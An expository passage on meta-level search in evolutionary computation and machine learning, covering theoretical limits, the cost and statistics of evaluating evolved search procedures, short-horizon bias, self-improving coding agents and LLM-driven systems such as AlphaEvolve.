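With a time limit, running a procedure always gives an answer, but a quicker method might exist. Teytaud (2006), in *Why Simulation-Based Approachs with Combined Fitness are a Good Approach*, proves a limit on how much quicker it can be. The theorem is about which numbers short programs can print. Call a number hard, for a time limit T and a size limit S, if no program of size S or less prints it within T steps. The obvious way to find out whether a number is hard is to run every short program for T steps. Suppose that a cleverer method takes at most C steps. Teytaud's argument goes like this:

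1. Use the clever method to test 1, 2, 3 and so on, until it reports the first hard number, y.
2. This search is itself a short program that prints y. It takes about y × C steps, plus some time Q to work out the two limits.
3. Because y is hard, no program that short can print it within T steps. So Q + y × C must be greater than T, which means that C is greater than (T − Q)/y.
4. At most 2^S programs are short enough to count, and each prints at most one number. So at most 2^S numbers are not hard, and y cannot be much larger than 2^S.

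In the theorem, the size limit S and the step limit T both depend on a number n. S grows only as fast as the logarithm of n, so 2^S grows like a power of n, such as n³. If T grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ, the number of steps any method needs is at least T divided by some polynomial in n. Suppose, for illustration, that n is 100, T is 2ⁿ and the polynomial is n³. Then T is about 10³⁰, and even a perfect method would need about 10²⁴ steps, a millionth of T.

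Teytaud concludes that simulation time is unavoidable and counts this in favour of genetic programming, which judges programs by running them. The proof supports this conclusion for the general problem, but it has limited bearing on a real meta-level search because it concerns the worst case over all short programs, with time limits that grow exponentially. Teytaud acknowledges that automatic programming may be easier in restricted settings. A polynomial factor can also be very large in practice. A test that took a thousandth of the computing time of a full run would make many meta-level searches feasible, and the theorem does not rule out such a test.

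Teytaud's second result, which applies to any search for better programs, is that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program that always stops and return an equivalent program that is close to the shortest or the fastest possible. A search can still approach the best program by testing candidates on more and more examples, if its fitness measure includes both speed and size. But no finite number of examples can prove that the search has found the best program.

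### Operators that produce later operators

The search procedures discussed so far stay fixed throughout a run. In autoconstruction, the procedure evolves during the run, so an operator's value depends partly on operators that do not exist yet.

Toussaint asks how evolution could favour children that are likely to have children that are likely to have children, and so on, with high fitness. One of Toussaint's examples shows how this differs from favouring fit children. Two genomes produce the string abab. One spells it out letter by letter, and the other contains two copies of x and a rule that x stands for ab. The strings are identical, so the genomes get the same score. If the best string is cbcb, the genome with the rule can reach it in a single mutation, by changing the a in the rule to a c, while the other genome needs two. This advantage comes from the better representation, and no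 test of the present string can detect it.

Selection therefore rewards a good way of making children only after a delay. It cannot favour the genome with the rule until that genome has had better children, which Toussaint calls a first-order delay. If two genomes have equal scores and equally good children but differ only in their grandchildren, the delay is two generations. Two genomes can be indistinguishable for any number of generations and still have different prospects afterwards.

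Leaving selection aside, one can write this as a chain of averages. Let V₀(g) be the score of program g, and let M(h | g) be the chance that g produces h as its child. Then

Vₖ₊₁(g) = Σ M(h | g) · Vₖ(h)

where the sum runs over all possible children. V₁ is the average score of the children, V₂ that of the grandchildren, and so on. If a system estimates these values by making ten children for every program, V₁ takes 10 evaluations, V₂ takes 100 and V₃ takes 1,000, all to judge one program. Edmonds's measure, the average change in fitness from an operator's input to its output, looks only one step ahead.

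Such a search is still possible despite the regress, because every run ends and its final result already includes whatever the later operators contributed. Toussaint also proves that selection tends to favour genomes whose offspring have high fitness, even though nobody calculates how good each genome's way of producing offspring is. But the proof assumes an infinite population. In a finite one, a lineage with a good way of producing offspring can die out by chance before its advantage shows.

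A coding agent's early score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. Zhang and colleagues had reasoned that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself, because changing its own code is a programming task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two self-improving systems and two sets of programming tasks by comparing agents' scores with the best results among their descendants. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, so the scores accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in the descendants' results.

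Wang and colleagues' own system rates an agent by the combined results of the agent and all its descendants so far. Suppose agent A passes 5 tests out of 10 and its descendants pass 8 out of 20, while agent B passes 4 out of 10 and its descendants pass 14 out of 20. A has the better score, but its line has passed 43% of its tests and B's has passed 60%, so the system is more likely to build on B. Wang and colleagues left the branch with the best descendant out of the calculation, and the measure still had correlations of 0.51 to 0.87 with the best descendants' results. It is a much better guide than the agent's own score, but it requires the system to produce and test some descendants first, so the improvement comes from doing more of the search.

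A search procedure is harder to judge when the system plans further ahead. In *Hyperagents* (2026), an agent can also rewrite the procedure it uses to propose changes, and it may propose a change intended to improve performance many generations later. Someone who tests only the next version cannot distinguish such a change from a useless one.

### What the runs cost

In May 2000 Sandberg (2000), in a message headed *Re: (meta-)meta-design*, gave a simple count for genetic algorithms that evolve genetic algorithms. With N candidates at the meta level, M candidates at the base level and k repeats for each meta-level candidate, one generation at the meta level takes

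k × N × M

evaluations. Sandberg had experimented with such systems a little and found that they generally made slow progress. The repeats were the expensive part.

Sandberg's formula leaves out the number of generations at the base level, so it is easier to count complete runs. Suppose that a meta-level search keeps 100 procedures, judges each one by 20 runs and continues for 50 generations. It needs

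100 × 20 × 50 = 100,000 runs

If each run takes 50,000 evaluations, as in the modest example at the start, the whole search takes 5 billion. How long that takes depends on the problem. If a run takes one second, the search takes 28 hours on a single processor. If a run takes 80 hours, like the runs that matched recent circuit patents, the search takes 8 million hours, or about 913 years, doing one run at a time. A thousand clusters like Koza's could do it in eleven months.

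By Koza's forecast, twenty years of progress in computer speed would cut the 913 years to 33 days. But researchers would also take on harder problems, whose runs would again be long. It is therefore best to compare the time a meta-level search takes with that of an ordinary run in the same period. Here the search takes 100,000 times as long.

Leitl (2000), in a reply to Sandberg, suggested using evolvable hardware, chips whose circuits can change. Special hardware makes each evaluation faster but does not reduce the number of evaluations, which rises steeply with each added level. Evolving the meta-level search itself with the same settings would take 100,000 complete meta-level searches of 100,000 runs each, or 10 billion runs. Even at one second per run, they would take 317 years on one processor. People would still have to write the highest level. Inman Harvey compared this regress to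 the story in which the earth rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on.

### How many runs it takes to see a difference

The figure of 20 runs per procedure is low. Suppose that one procedure succeeds in 50% of its runs and another in 60%. An experimenter wants a test that would wrongly report a difference between equal procedures only 5% of the time, and would detect this real difference 80% of the time. The standard formula for the number of runs of each procedure is

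n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, n is about 385. Because the difference is squared, small improvements are extremely expensive to confirm:

| Success rates | Runs of each procedure |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 17 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
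| 50% and 51% | about 39,200 |

Early in a meta-level search, when some candidates are far better than others, 20 runs of each may be enough to tell them apart. Later, as the candidates become more alike, differences over 20 runs are mostly due to luck. If two procedures have true success rates of 50% and 60%, the better one wins a comparison over 20 runs each about 68% of the time. The worse one wins about 21% of the time, and the rest are ties.

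Picking the best of many candidates adds another error. If 100 procedures all have a true success rate of 50% and each is run 20 times, there is an 88% chance that at least one will succeed 15 times or more, and so appear to have a rate of at least 75%. A search that selects this procedure has gained nothing, and the procedure's apparent advantage will vanish when somebody tests it again. Sandberg warned that with this much noise the scores at the meta level become very random, and that such a search may never settle on good procedures.

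A meta-level search can tolerate some wrong comparisons, since ordinary selection also gives inferior programs a chance, and the descendants of a good procedure will get further tests. It can also stop testing a candidate early if the first few runs go badly. Evolution therefore doesn't strictly need 385 runs per candidate, although supporting a claim of a 10-point improvement at the end takes about that many. Giving every candidate 385 runs would raise the total from 100,000 to 1,925,000 runs, which would take about 17,600 years of computing at 80 hours per run.

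### When a better procedure pays for itself

An expensive search can still be worthwhile if many people use its result. Let r be the number of training runs, c the cost of a training run as a fraction of the cost of a later run, and g the fraction of the cost that the new procedure saves on each later problem. If each problem takes one run, the investment pays off after

r × c / g

problems. Suppose that the meta-level search takes 100,000 runs and finds a procedure that halves the cost of later runs. Each later problem then saves half a run, so the search has paid for itself after 200,000 problems. Koza's list of human-competitive results, by comparison, had 76 entries after more than twenty years.

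The calculation looks very different if the search can train on cheap problems:

| Training runs | Cost of a training run, relative to a later run | Saving on each later run | Problems needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | the same | 50% | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | a thousandth | 50% | 200 |
| 100,000 | a thousandth | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1,925,000 | a thousandth | 50% | 3,850 |

If the later runs take 80 hours each, a training problem that needs a thousandth of the time takes 4.8 minutes per run, and the whole meta-level search takes eleven months instead of 913 years. A company with hundreds of similar design problems might well consider that. But the figure of 200 problems in the second row assumes that a procedure which halves the running time on small problems will also halve it on large ones. If the saving shrinks to 10% on the large problems, the company needs 1,000 of them to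 recover the time spent on the search, and if there is no saving, it never recovers that time.

The investment could be more worthwhile than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, researchers share procedures, so the later problems can belong to anyone who uses the method. An improvement to something as common as crossover could be used on 200,000 problems fairly soon, since a single study may involve thousands of runs. Second, a new procedure might solve problems that no existing one can, as autoconstruction briefly seemed to do with String Differences. The formula does not apply in that case, because no number of ordinary runs would have produced the same result.

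## Whether a cheap trial can stand in for a full run

A trial that needs a thousandth of the computation of a full run makes a meta-level search practical, provided that procedures that do well in the trials also do well in full runs. The trial scores can be inaccurate as long as they usually pick the same winners as full runs would, because a fitness score ultimately determines only whether a candidate has children, as Langdon (2022) points out in *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second*. Teller and Andre had already used this fact to save work in ordinary genetic programming. Their method runs just enough test cases to tell which program would win a tournament if it ran them all.

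### Scoring an operator by its immediate gain

The quickest way to test an operator is to check whether the children it makes are better than their parents. This adds almost no computation, because the search has to score those programs anyway. Edmonds used this measure for the operator trees of meta-genetic programming, which he first described in 1998. He divided each child's fitness by the average fitness of its parents, then averaged the results over the pairs the operator worked on. An operator that only copies its parents scores exactly 1.

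The first trials failed because the programs soon became too alike. To find out why, Edmonds examined a single round of variation. He generated 200 random operators and 10,000 random logical programs, whose task was to determine whether the number of ones among three bits is even. He applied each operator to 50 pairs of parents, with fitter programs more likely to be parents. The programs' mean fitness rose only from 4.01 to 4.06, slightly less than selection alone would have achieved. The standard deviation of fitness fell from 0.64 to 0.58, and the average tree depth fell from 7 to 6.15.

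Of the 200 operators, 59 only copied. Operators that combined material from both parents lowered fitness on average, and those equivalent to half of ordinary crossover multiplied fitness by about 0.98. Crossover is therefore worse than doing nothing when judged by immediate gain. But it preserved variety well, and Edmonds suspected that an occasional large improvement matters more than the average.

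The average score of an operator's children can mislead. Suppose all parents score 8. One operator makes 99 children that score 7.8 and one that scores 12, while another copies its parents 100 times. The first operator's children average 7.842, or 0.98 times the parents' score, and the second's average 8. The first operator is still far more useful, because selection in the next generation will discard most of the poor children and favour the one that scores 12. The average hides this because it gives every child the same weight.

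Edmonds had to make several changes before the method worked. He removed three elements from the operator language, including the terminals that mark a random node, because operators without them preserved more variety. He averaged each operator's score over three generations, gave new operators a score of 1, and heavily penalized those that only copied. Without this penalty, copying operators took over the population, since most operators that changed anything scored below 1. The remaining differences in score were so small that he also had to magnify them by ranking. The score then reflected his judgement about what a good operator looks like as well as the measured gain.

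The main test was a harder, four-bit parity problem in which programs could use only AND, OR and NOT. Edmonds ran both methods 14 times with 600 programs, and the meta version also had 200 evolving operators. The meta version's best run found a perfect solution after 36 generations, which he counts as 28,800 evaluations. The best ordinary run took 93 generations, or 55,800 evaluations. The 28,800 figure equals 36 × 800, so it seems to include the operators. The operators need no tests of their own, and counting only the programs would give 21,600.

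Comparing the best of 14 runs with the best of another 14 gives very weak evidence that one procedure is faster, because the fastest run depends heavily on luck and is a poor guide to a typical run. Suppose, as a rough model, that two identical procedures each have the same small chance of success in every generation. About 68% of the time, their best times out of 14 runs would differ by a factor of at least 1.94, the gap Edmonds found. Real runs need some generations before they can succeed at all, which makes such a large gap less likely, but the result is still compatible with no real difference. It shows that evolved operators can solve the problem, but to show that they usually solve it faster, Edmonds would have had to compare success rates or median times over many more runs.

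With evolved operators, fitness rose almost in a straight line and then stopped, whereas ordinary genetic programming slowed gradually without stopping completely. Edmonds describes the version with evolved operators as greedier, as one would expect when operators are chosen for immediate gain. It was also brittle. Some operators evolved to enlarge the programs by grafting several times at once, which slowed the runs. When Edmonds limited tree depth to about 10, progress ended after some 30 generations, as soon as the programs reached the limit, and the surviving operators then did little more than copy.

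A later design suggests that judging an operator by immediate gain works better if the rest of the search protects variety. *Self-adaptation of Genetic Operators Through Genetic Programming Techniques* (Cruz-Salinas and Gomez Perdomo, 2017) builds operator trees from familiar steps, such as averaging two parents or adding random noise to one number. A child replaces its parent only if it is at least as good. An operator gains a point for each child that beats its parent and loses a point for each child that does not, and its score determines whether its chance of being used again rises or falls.

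They tested this on standard mathematical functions, many with 1,000 variables, and repeated each experiment 50 times. On the hardest functions, their system kept improving for much longer than an ordinary genetic algorithm and reached better results. It also beat an earlier system that adapts how often it uses each operator in a fixed set, so evolving the operators' form seems to have helped. Bad children did no damage here because they never replaced their parents. But voting still penalises rare large improvements. The operator in the example above would receive one vote for and 99 against.

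### Shortening the run

A longer trial runs the whole procedure but stops it early. This works if the procedures that lead early also lead at the end. Machine learning researchers have found a systematic reason why early leaders often don't stay ahead.

The finding comes from research on optimisers, the methods that adjust a neural network's numerical weights during training. An optimiser repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that seems to reduce the network's error. It estimates that direction from a small sample of the data, so each step is partly noise. A learned optimiser is one whose own rules come from training, usually on runs much shorter than the ones it is meant for.

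Suppose that the error has two parts. One comes from noise and is proportional to the size of the steps. The other starts at 50 and shrinks slowly, at a speed that is also proportional to the step size. Large steps leave a noise error of 10 and halve the slow part every 100 steps. Steps a tenth as large leave a noise error of 1 and halve the slow part every 1,000 steps. The total error is then:

| Length of run | Large steps | Small steps |
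|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 56.7 | 50.7 |
| 100 steps | 35.0 | 47.7 |
| 1,000 steps | 10.0 | 26.0 |

Small steps do better in a trial of ten steps, because they reduce the noise immediately, while the slow part has hardly begun to shrink. Over 1,000 steps, they are the wrong choice. The best plan is to take large steps for most of the run and small ones at the end. If the noise error adjusts immediately, 900 large steps followed by 100 small ones bring the total down to about 1.1.

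Yuhuai Wu, Mengye Ren, Renjie Liao and Roger Grosse named this effect short-horizon bias in 2018. They derived it mathematically for a simple noisy problem and then confirmed it on neural networks. Even when each trial lasted 100 steps, which was fairly long for such work, automatic tuning chose step sizes several orders of magnitude too small. Running more short trials does not help, because the error is not due to chance.

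One solution is to run long trials. VeLO, a learned optimiser that Google researchers presented in 2022, took about 4,000 months of computing on Google's specialised AI chips to train. In 2025 Abhinav Moudgil and colleagues presented Celo, which took only 24 hours to train on graphics processors and outperformed tuned hand-designed optimisers on a varied set of tasks outside its training. Benjamin Thérien and colleagues found in 2024 that a learned optimiser also worked in runs 25 times as long as those it had learned from, if they scaled its steps correctly for networks of different sizes. Training on short runs can therefore produce good optimisers for long ones, depending on the design, but only long runs can confirm that it has worked.

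Evolved search procedures show a milder version of the problem. In *Evolving Continuous Optimisers from Scratch*, Lones (2021) used Push, the language of Spector's autoconstructive systems, to evolve methods for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each program proposes one new point per run, and a fixed outer loop runs it repeatedly. In some versions, several copies of the program search at once and can look up one another's best points. During evolution, Lones limited each trial to 1,000 evaluations of a ten-variable function.

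Lones then tested the best programs with ten times as many evaluations and up to 50 variables. He compared them with G-CMA-ES, a strong hand-designed method from the same family as the algorithms that van Rijn and colleagues split into components. The table gives average ranks among six methods, five of them evolved, over nine functions, and lower is better. The two evolved methods shown were trained on the Schwefel and Rastrigin functions.

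| Variables | Evaluations | G-CMA-ES | Trained on Schwefel | Trained on Rastrigin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.56 | 2.44 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 4.11 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 2.33 | 2.11 | 4.11 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 2.00 | 2.22 | 5.22 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.56 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 2.44 | 3.33 | 3.00 |

With 1,000 evaluations, the Schwefel program has a better average rank than G-CMA-ES at every problem size. With 10,000, it only ties at 10 variables and falls behind at 30 and 50. All the evolved programs kept improving in the longer runs, so they had not learned to stop after 1,000 evaluations. Lones concludes that short training favours methods that progress quickly at first but may be less competitive later. The gap at 10,000 evaluations is clearest on the sphere function, a smooth bowl with a single lowest point. With 50 variables, G-CMA-ES came within a hundred-millionth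 of the minimum, while the Schwefel program still had an error of about 6,500.

### Training on easy problems

Lones's trials also saved computation by using small problems and only one function at a time. To keep the programs from memorising the answer, Lones randomly shifted, stretched and flipped the function in every trial. One evolutionary run still took 100 million evaluations, because it tested about 10,000 programs ten times each, with 1,000 evaluations per test. Lones did 200 such runs for each of five training functions. This was possible only because the functions take very little time to compute. Some of the functions in the final test take about a hundred times as long.

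The programs worked surprisingly well beyond the conditions they were trained on. The Schwefel program was trained on only one of the nine functions, with ten variables, yet it outranked G-CMA-ES in all three of the short tests. It searches around its current point at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, moving outwards only when the nearer areas yield nothing, which explains why it can handle functions of very different widths. But G-CMA-ES was always best on two of the most complex functions, neither of which was used for training.

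Results on a small problem were a less reliable guide to which program would be best on a large one. At ten variables and 1,000 evaluations, the Schwefel program was clearly the best of the five evolved methods, followed by the Rastrigin program. At 50 variables the Rastrigin program overtook it and even beat G-CMA-ES. The program trained on the sphere, the easiest function, fell from third to last among the five. A meta-level search could have used the small problems to narrow the five programs to the best two, but not to pick the better of those two.

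In *Evolving Evolutionary Algorithms Using Linear Genetic Programming* (2021, first appeared in 2005), Oltean evolved complete rules for making each generation from the last. Each rule is a program of 80 instructions that act on 40 numbered candidate solutions. An instruction might put a mutated copy of solution 5 in place 0, for example, or combine solutions 0 and 2 and store the child in place 2. People supplied the loop over generations and the mutation and crossover operators, so evolution only had to find the order in which to apply the operators. This avoids the difficulty of evolving nested loops.

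Oltean trained each evolved algorithm on a single problem and then tested it on others. For mathematical functions, each candidate's score was its average over 500 runs on one simple function with five variables. The best evolved algorithm beat a standard genetic algorithm on all ten test functions when both performed the same number of operations. Its apparent advantage came from doing more evaluations, since it created 56 new solutions per generation and the standard algorithm only 20. When Oltean gave the standard algorithm 56 as well, the evolved one was better on three functions, equal on two and worse on five. The only three statistically significant differences all favoured the standard algorithm.

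The results were better for the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. Oltean trained on a map of 48 cities, with 25 runs per candidate, and a complete meta-level search took about a day on an ordinary computer of the time. The evolved algorithm found shorter tours than a standard genetic algorithm on all 27 test maps, 26 of them new to it, using the same number of evaluations. The standard algorithm's tours were between 0.38% and 5.79% longer. They were 2.77% longer on the largest map, which had 657 cities, so the evolved algorithm kept much of its advantage on a much larger problem.

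Oltean also tried the quadratic assignment problem, which asks how to place facilities so that those with heavy traffic between them are close together. After training on ten facilities, the evolved algorithm again won on every test problem, but the size of its lead varied widely. One family of test problems comes in six sizes:

| Facilities | Extra cost of the standard algorithm's solution |
|---|---|
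| 20 | 3.40% |
| 25 | 2.02% |
| 30 | 1.62% |
| 35 | 1.46% |
| 50 | 0.45% |
| 60 | 0.21% |

The evolved algorithm's lead shrinks steadily as the problems move away from the size used in training. Part of the decline may come from the problems themselves, because most arrangements in large random problems of this type are nearly equally good, which leaves any method less to gain. Still, anyone who used the 3.40% to forecast the gain on larger problems would have expected too much. Oltean also acknowledges that the standard algorithm was weak. It did not keep the best solution found so far from one generation to the next, and it did much worse than other published methods. The experiments therefore show only that an evolved procedure can beat a poor one on new problems.

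In 2025, Google DeepMind produced much stronger evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A learning rule specifies how the agent changes after each stretch of experience. People had always designed the best rules. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues instead represented the rule as a neural network and let many agents learn with it in 57 Atari video games. They calculated how small changes to the rule would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusted the rule accordingly. Their method searches for a better learning procedure, though not by genetic programming, and it raises the same question about what can be learned from a trial.

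The discovered rule outperformed every existing rule on the Atari games. Oh and colleagues then applied it, unchanged, to games that had not been used to discover it. It beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game, and would have taken third place in a 2021 competition on NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. When they expanded the training set to 103 games, the rule improved further on the unseen ones.

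The choice of training problems was crucial. When Oh and colleagues repeated the discovery process with 57 simple grid worlds, in which an agent moves around a small board, the resulting rule was much worse on Atari. The Atari games were demanding training problems, but discovery still took little computation for what it achieved. The best rule took about 600 million steps of experience per game, equivalent to three ordinary experiments on the full set of games. The method saved computation by extracting more information from each run. It could adjust the rule many times while the agents were still learning, whereas an evolutionary search usually gets a single score from a complete run.

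### Keeping a change only while it pays

All these trials take place before anyone relies on the procedure. Schmidhuber's alternative is to adopt a change immediately, keep working, and undo the change if the results do not improve. The system's ordinary work serves as the trial, so no separate test runs are needed. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) gives the exact rule.

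The system has a single life that starts at time 0 and never resets. Whenever it changes its own way of choosing actions, it saves the old version on a stack, together with the time and the total reward so far. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the times of the changes still in force, from oldest to newest. At each check, the system undoes the newest changes until

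R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

The average reward since each surviving change must be higher than the average since the previous one, and the average since the first must be higher than the average over the whole life. Time spent on learning and checking counts too, so a change that brings more reward can fail if it takes too long to learn.

Suppose that a system earns 100 points in its first 100 steps and then makes change 1. It earns 200 points in the next 100 steps and makes change 2, after which it earns only 50 points in 50 steps. At step 250 it makes change 3 and earns 250 points in the following 50 steps. The outcome depends on when it checks:

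| Average reward per step | Check at step 250, before change 3 | Check at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Since the start | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Since change 1 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| Since change 2 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Since change 3 | – | 5.00 |

At step 250, change 2 fails because 1.00 is less than 1.67, so the system undoes it and keeps change 1. If the first check comes at step 300 instead, all three changes survive. Keeping change 2 is right if it helped change 3 work, a possibility that the rule allows for and Edmonds's measure of immediate gain does not, but wrong if change 3 would have worked just as well without it. The rule cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only one history. Schmidhuber had conceded in the earlier report that a change that looks useful may be a fluke, and that later, genuinely useful changes can hide its harm.

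When to check is therefore important, and nobody can know in advance how long a reward will take to arrive. In one version, the instructions that modify the system can also postpone the next check, so the system can learn how long to wait.

The 1997 experiments compare the same learner with and without the rule. This is a fairer test than the earlier ones, in which a system without self-modification could hardly learn. The learner searches for short programs that steer an agent through a maze to a series of goals, trying likely and fast programs first. Whenever it finds a solution, it makes that solution's instructions more likely in future searches. This usually helps with the next goal, but it can also bias the learner too strongly towards an old solution.

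The maze had seven goals, which the learner faced in four sets of increasing difficulty. When it carried its experience over from set to set, it needed 1.82 million steps in total without the success-story rule and 873,000 with it. When it started afresh with each set, it needed 1.67 million without the rule and 1.05 million with it. By the end, the learner that carried its experience over had 996 adjustments in force without the rule and 63 with it, or about 6% as many. For the learner that started afresh, the figure was about 16%.

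Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute one of the largest savings to the rule's correction of a specific mistake. After finding the fifth goal, the learner strongly favoured the shortest program that reached it, although a slightly longer one would have been a better starting point for the sixth. As time passed without new rewards, the rule undid some of the adjustments, and the sixth solution became easier to find. The rule also made the learner less sensitive to how strongly it adjusted its probabilities after each success. Without the rule, many settings failed completely.

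In another experiment, a self-modifying system like Schmidhuber's earlier one had to compute increasingly difficult formulas, ending with (x + y − z)⁸. It succeeded after about 100 million attempts, whereas random search would have needed about 10¹⁷. Most of that difference probably came from the gradual increase in difficulty, which gave the system rewards to learn from along the way. The system made about 500,000 changes to itself, and only about 200 remained at the end.

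This method of finding out about long-term effects takes the least extra computation, since it adds almost nothing to the work itself. However, each bad change stays in place until the next check, which may be unacceptable outside a simulation. Each change also gets only one trial, and its effect is easily confused with other causes. Almost any change will appear to have sped up the rewards if the tasks get easier, and the system may undo helpful changes if the tasks keep getting harder. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes little sense where rewards fall whatever the system does, and that they can say nothing in general about how fast the system will improve.

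### How many settings are good enough

A trial also has to be more accurate when good procedures are rarer. If one candidate in a million works, even a small error rate will fill the population with false successes. But if one in twenty works, a few dozen full runs may be enough to find one, and there is little need for a substitute.

Sipper, Fu and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating the Parameter Space of Evolutionary Algorithms*, found the second situation when they looked for good numerical settings for genetic programming. They first used a genetic algorithm to evolve five settings: population size, number of generations, crossover rate, mutation rate and tournament size. It scored each set of values by carrying out complete runs on several problems. They tried various improvements over about two months and tens of thousands of runs. Good sets kept appearing, often in the random initial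 generation.

They therefore replaced the meta-level search with random choice. A set counted as successful only if the resulting runs reached a required accuracy on every problem in a group:

| Group of problems | Accuracy required | Random sets tried | Sets that worked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 varied problems | 97% (93% for spam detection) | 2,693 | 110 | 4.1% |
| 10 easier classification problems | 97% | 2,610 | 207 | 7.9% |
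| 10 harder classification problems | 88% | 5,432 | 48 | 0.9% |

At these rates, trying 72 random sets would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that works for the first group. The second group would need 37 and the third 338. Someone with only one problem to solve would probably need far fewer, because these sets had to work on a whole group at once. The successful sets had little in common. Their crossover and mutation rates could each be high or low, although making both low was probably a mistake.

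The problems were not trivial. Sipper and colleagues also generated about 47 million random programs for the first group and 205 million for the third, and none met the same standard. Selection and variation were therefore essential, but their exact settings mattered much less than people often assume.

This suggests that evolving the settings may bring little benefit, with two reservations. Sipper and colleagues tested only whether a set of settings worked, not how much computation it needed. In the first experiment, population size and number of generations could each range from 100 to 1,000, so one successful set might use 100 times as many evaluations as another. Choosing among the successful sets could therefore still greatly reduce computation. Each set also had only one run per problem, so some successes and failures must have been luck.

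Other researchers have reported larger benefits from tuning. Sipper and colleagues cite Eiben and Smit, who call tuning highly rewarding and used an automatic tuner to improve even G-CMA-ES on a suite of 25 functions. They also cite a large study of software testing by Arcuri and Fraser, which found that tuning can help but that the usual defaults may be good enough. These findings are compatible, since many settings are adequate and tuning matters when someone needs the best possible performance or must repeat the same kind of run many times.

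The result also applies only to numbers that adjust a fixed design. When Helmuth and colleagues changed the variation operator, success rates rose significantly on up to 11 of their 25 problems. Finding such an operator is harder than choosing five numbers. Most random changes to a program's code break it, so a search can waste nearly all its trials on procedures that do not work.

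## Whether language models reduce the number of runs needed

A language model can replace random crossover and mutation as the source of new programs. Because it was trained on human code, more of its proposals work, and some draw on published methods. A meta-level search may therefore need fewer candidates, but judging each one still takes as many runs as before.

### When a better proposal is worth its price

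Suppose that a fraction f of all proposals improve on the current program. The search then needs 1/f proposals, on average, for each improvement. If a proposal takes m seconds to make and t seconds to test, an improvement takes

(m + t) / f

seconds. A random mutation takes almost no time to make, while a call to a language model might take ten seconds. If the model's proposals are 100 times as likely to help, it comes out ahead only when a test takes more than about a tenth of a second. Blind search may therefore still be the better choice for fitting a simple formula to 21 points. If a test takes five minutes, the model wins even if its proposals are only 4% more likely to help. Judging a search procedure usually takes minutes or hours, so language models suit the meta level particularly well.

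In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues compared random mutation with a language model's edits. They put errors into a working program for four-bit parity, the problem Edmonds had used, and measured how often a single change repaired all of them. As they added errors, the success rate of random mutation fell exponentially, while the language model's fell much more slowly. If a random change has one chance in 1,000 of fixing a given error, it has about one in a million of fixing two at once. A model that can identify the program's purpose can correct both in one edit. But parity is a textbook exercise, and the model's training data probably included many correct versions of it.

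### How AlphaEvolve makes and tests a program

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the best-known system of this kind, which they built at Google DeepMind. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The starting program can be crude, but it must run. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the documentation for customers, asks for code that is already correct and only needs to perform better. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

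1. It takes a parent program from a database, along with a few other programs as inspiration. The database keeps good programs of different types, so that one line of descent does not take over.
2. It writes a prompt containing these programs, their scores and some instructions. Users can add equations or research papers. A separate database evolves further instructions that the model itself has suggested.
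3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent and gives the text that should replace it.
4. The system applies the edits and tests the new program, starting with small or easy cases. Only promising programs go on to the harder ones.
5. The new program enters the database with its scores.

The models in 2025 were Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many ideas quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which produced fewer but better ones.

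In an example with an image classifier, the model increases the number of blocks in a neural network from three to six, replaces the training method with a newer one, and explains both changes in English. One reply can change several distant passages of code so that they still fit together, for example by adding a setting in one place and using it in another. Subtree crossover can do this only by luck, which was part of Woodward and Bai's complaint that it lacks context.

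The staged tests save computation whatever the source of the proposals. Suppose a full test takes an hour and a first stage takes a minute. If the first stage removes 90% of 1,000 candidates, testing the whole set takes about 117 hours instead of 1,000. Like any short trial, the first stage can remove candidates that start slowly but would do well in the full test.

### What AlphaEvolve found

The most famous result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, which takes 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The textbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied twice. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they do not work recursively on larger matrices. AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes in total.

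It reached this result by evolving a search procedure. The starting program was a standard numerical optimiser that looked for ways to multiply matrices. Fifteen successive mutations greatly improved it by adding random noise, a penalty for numbers that were not multiples of one half, and new schedules for several settings. Each version ran with several random seeds, and its score depended on the fewest multiplications it reached and on how many seeds reached that number.

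Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In eleven dimensions, for instance, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. For many of these problems, too, the evolving programs were search procedures, and each had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction so far. The early procedures were good at making large gains from a poor start, and the later ones at fine-tuning.

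These problems are unusually well suited to meta-level search because a single success is enough. Anyone can check the arrangement of 593 spheres, and it doesn't matter how often the program would find it again. A general-purpose search procedure, by contrast, has to do well on average.

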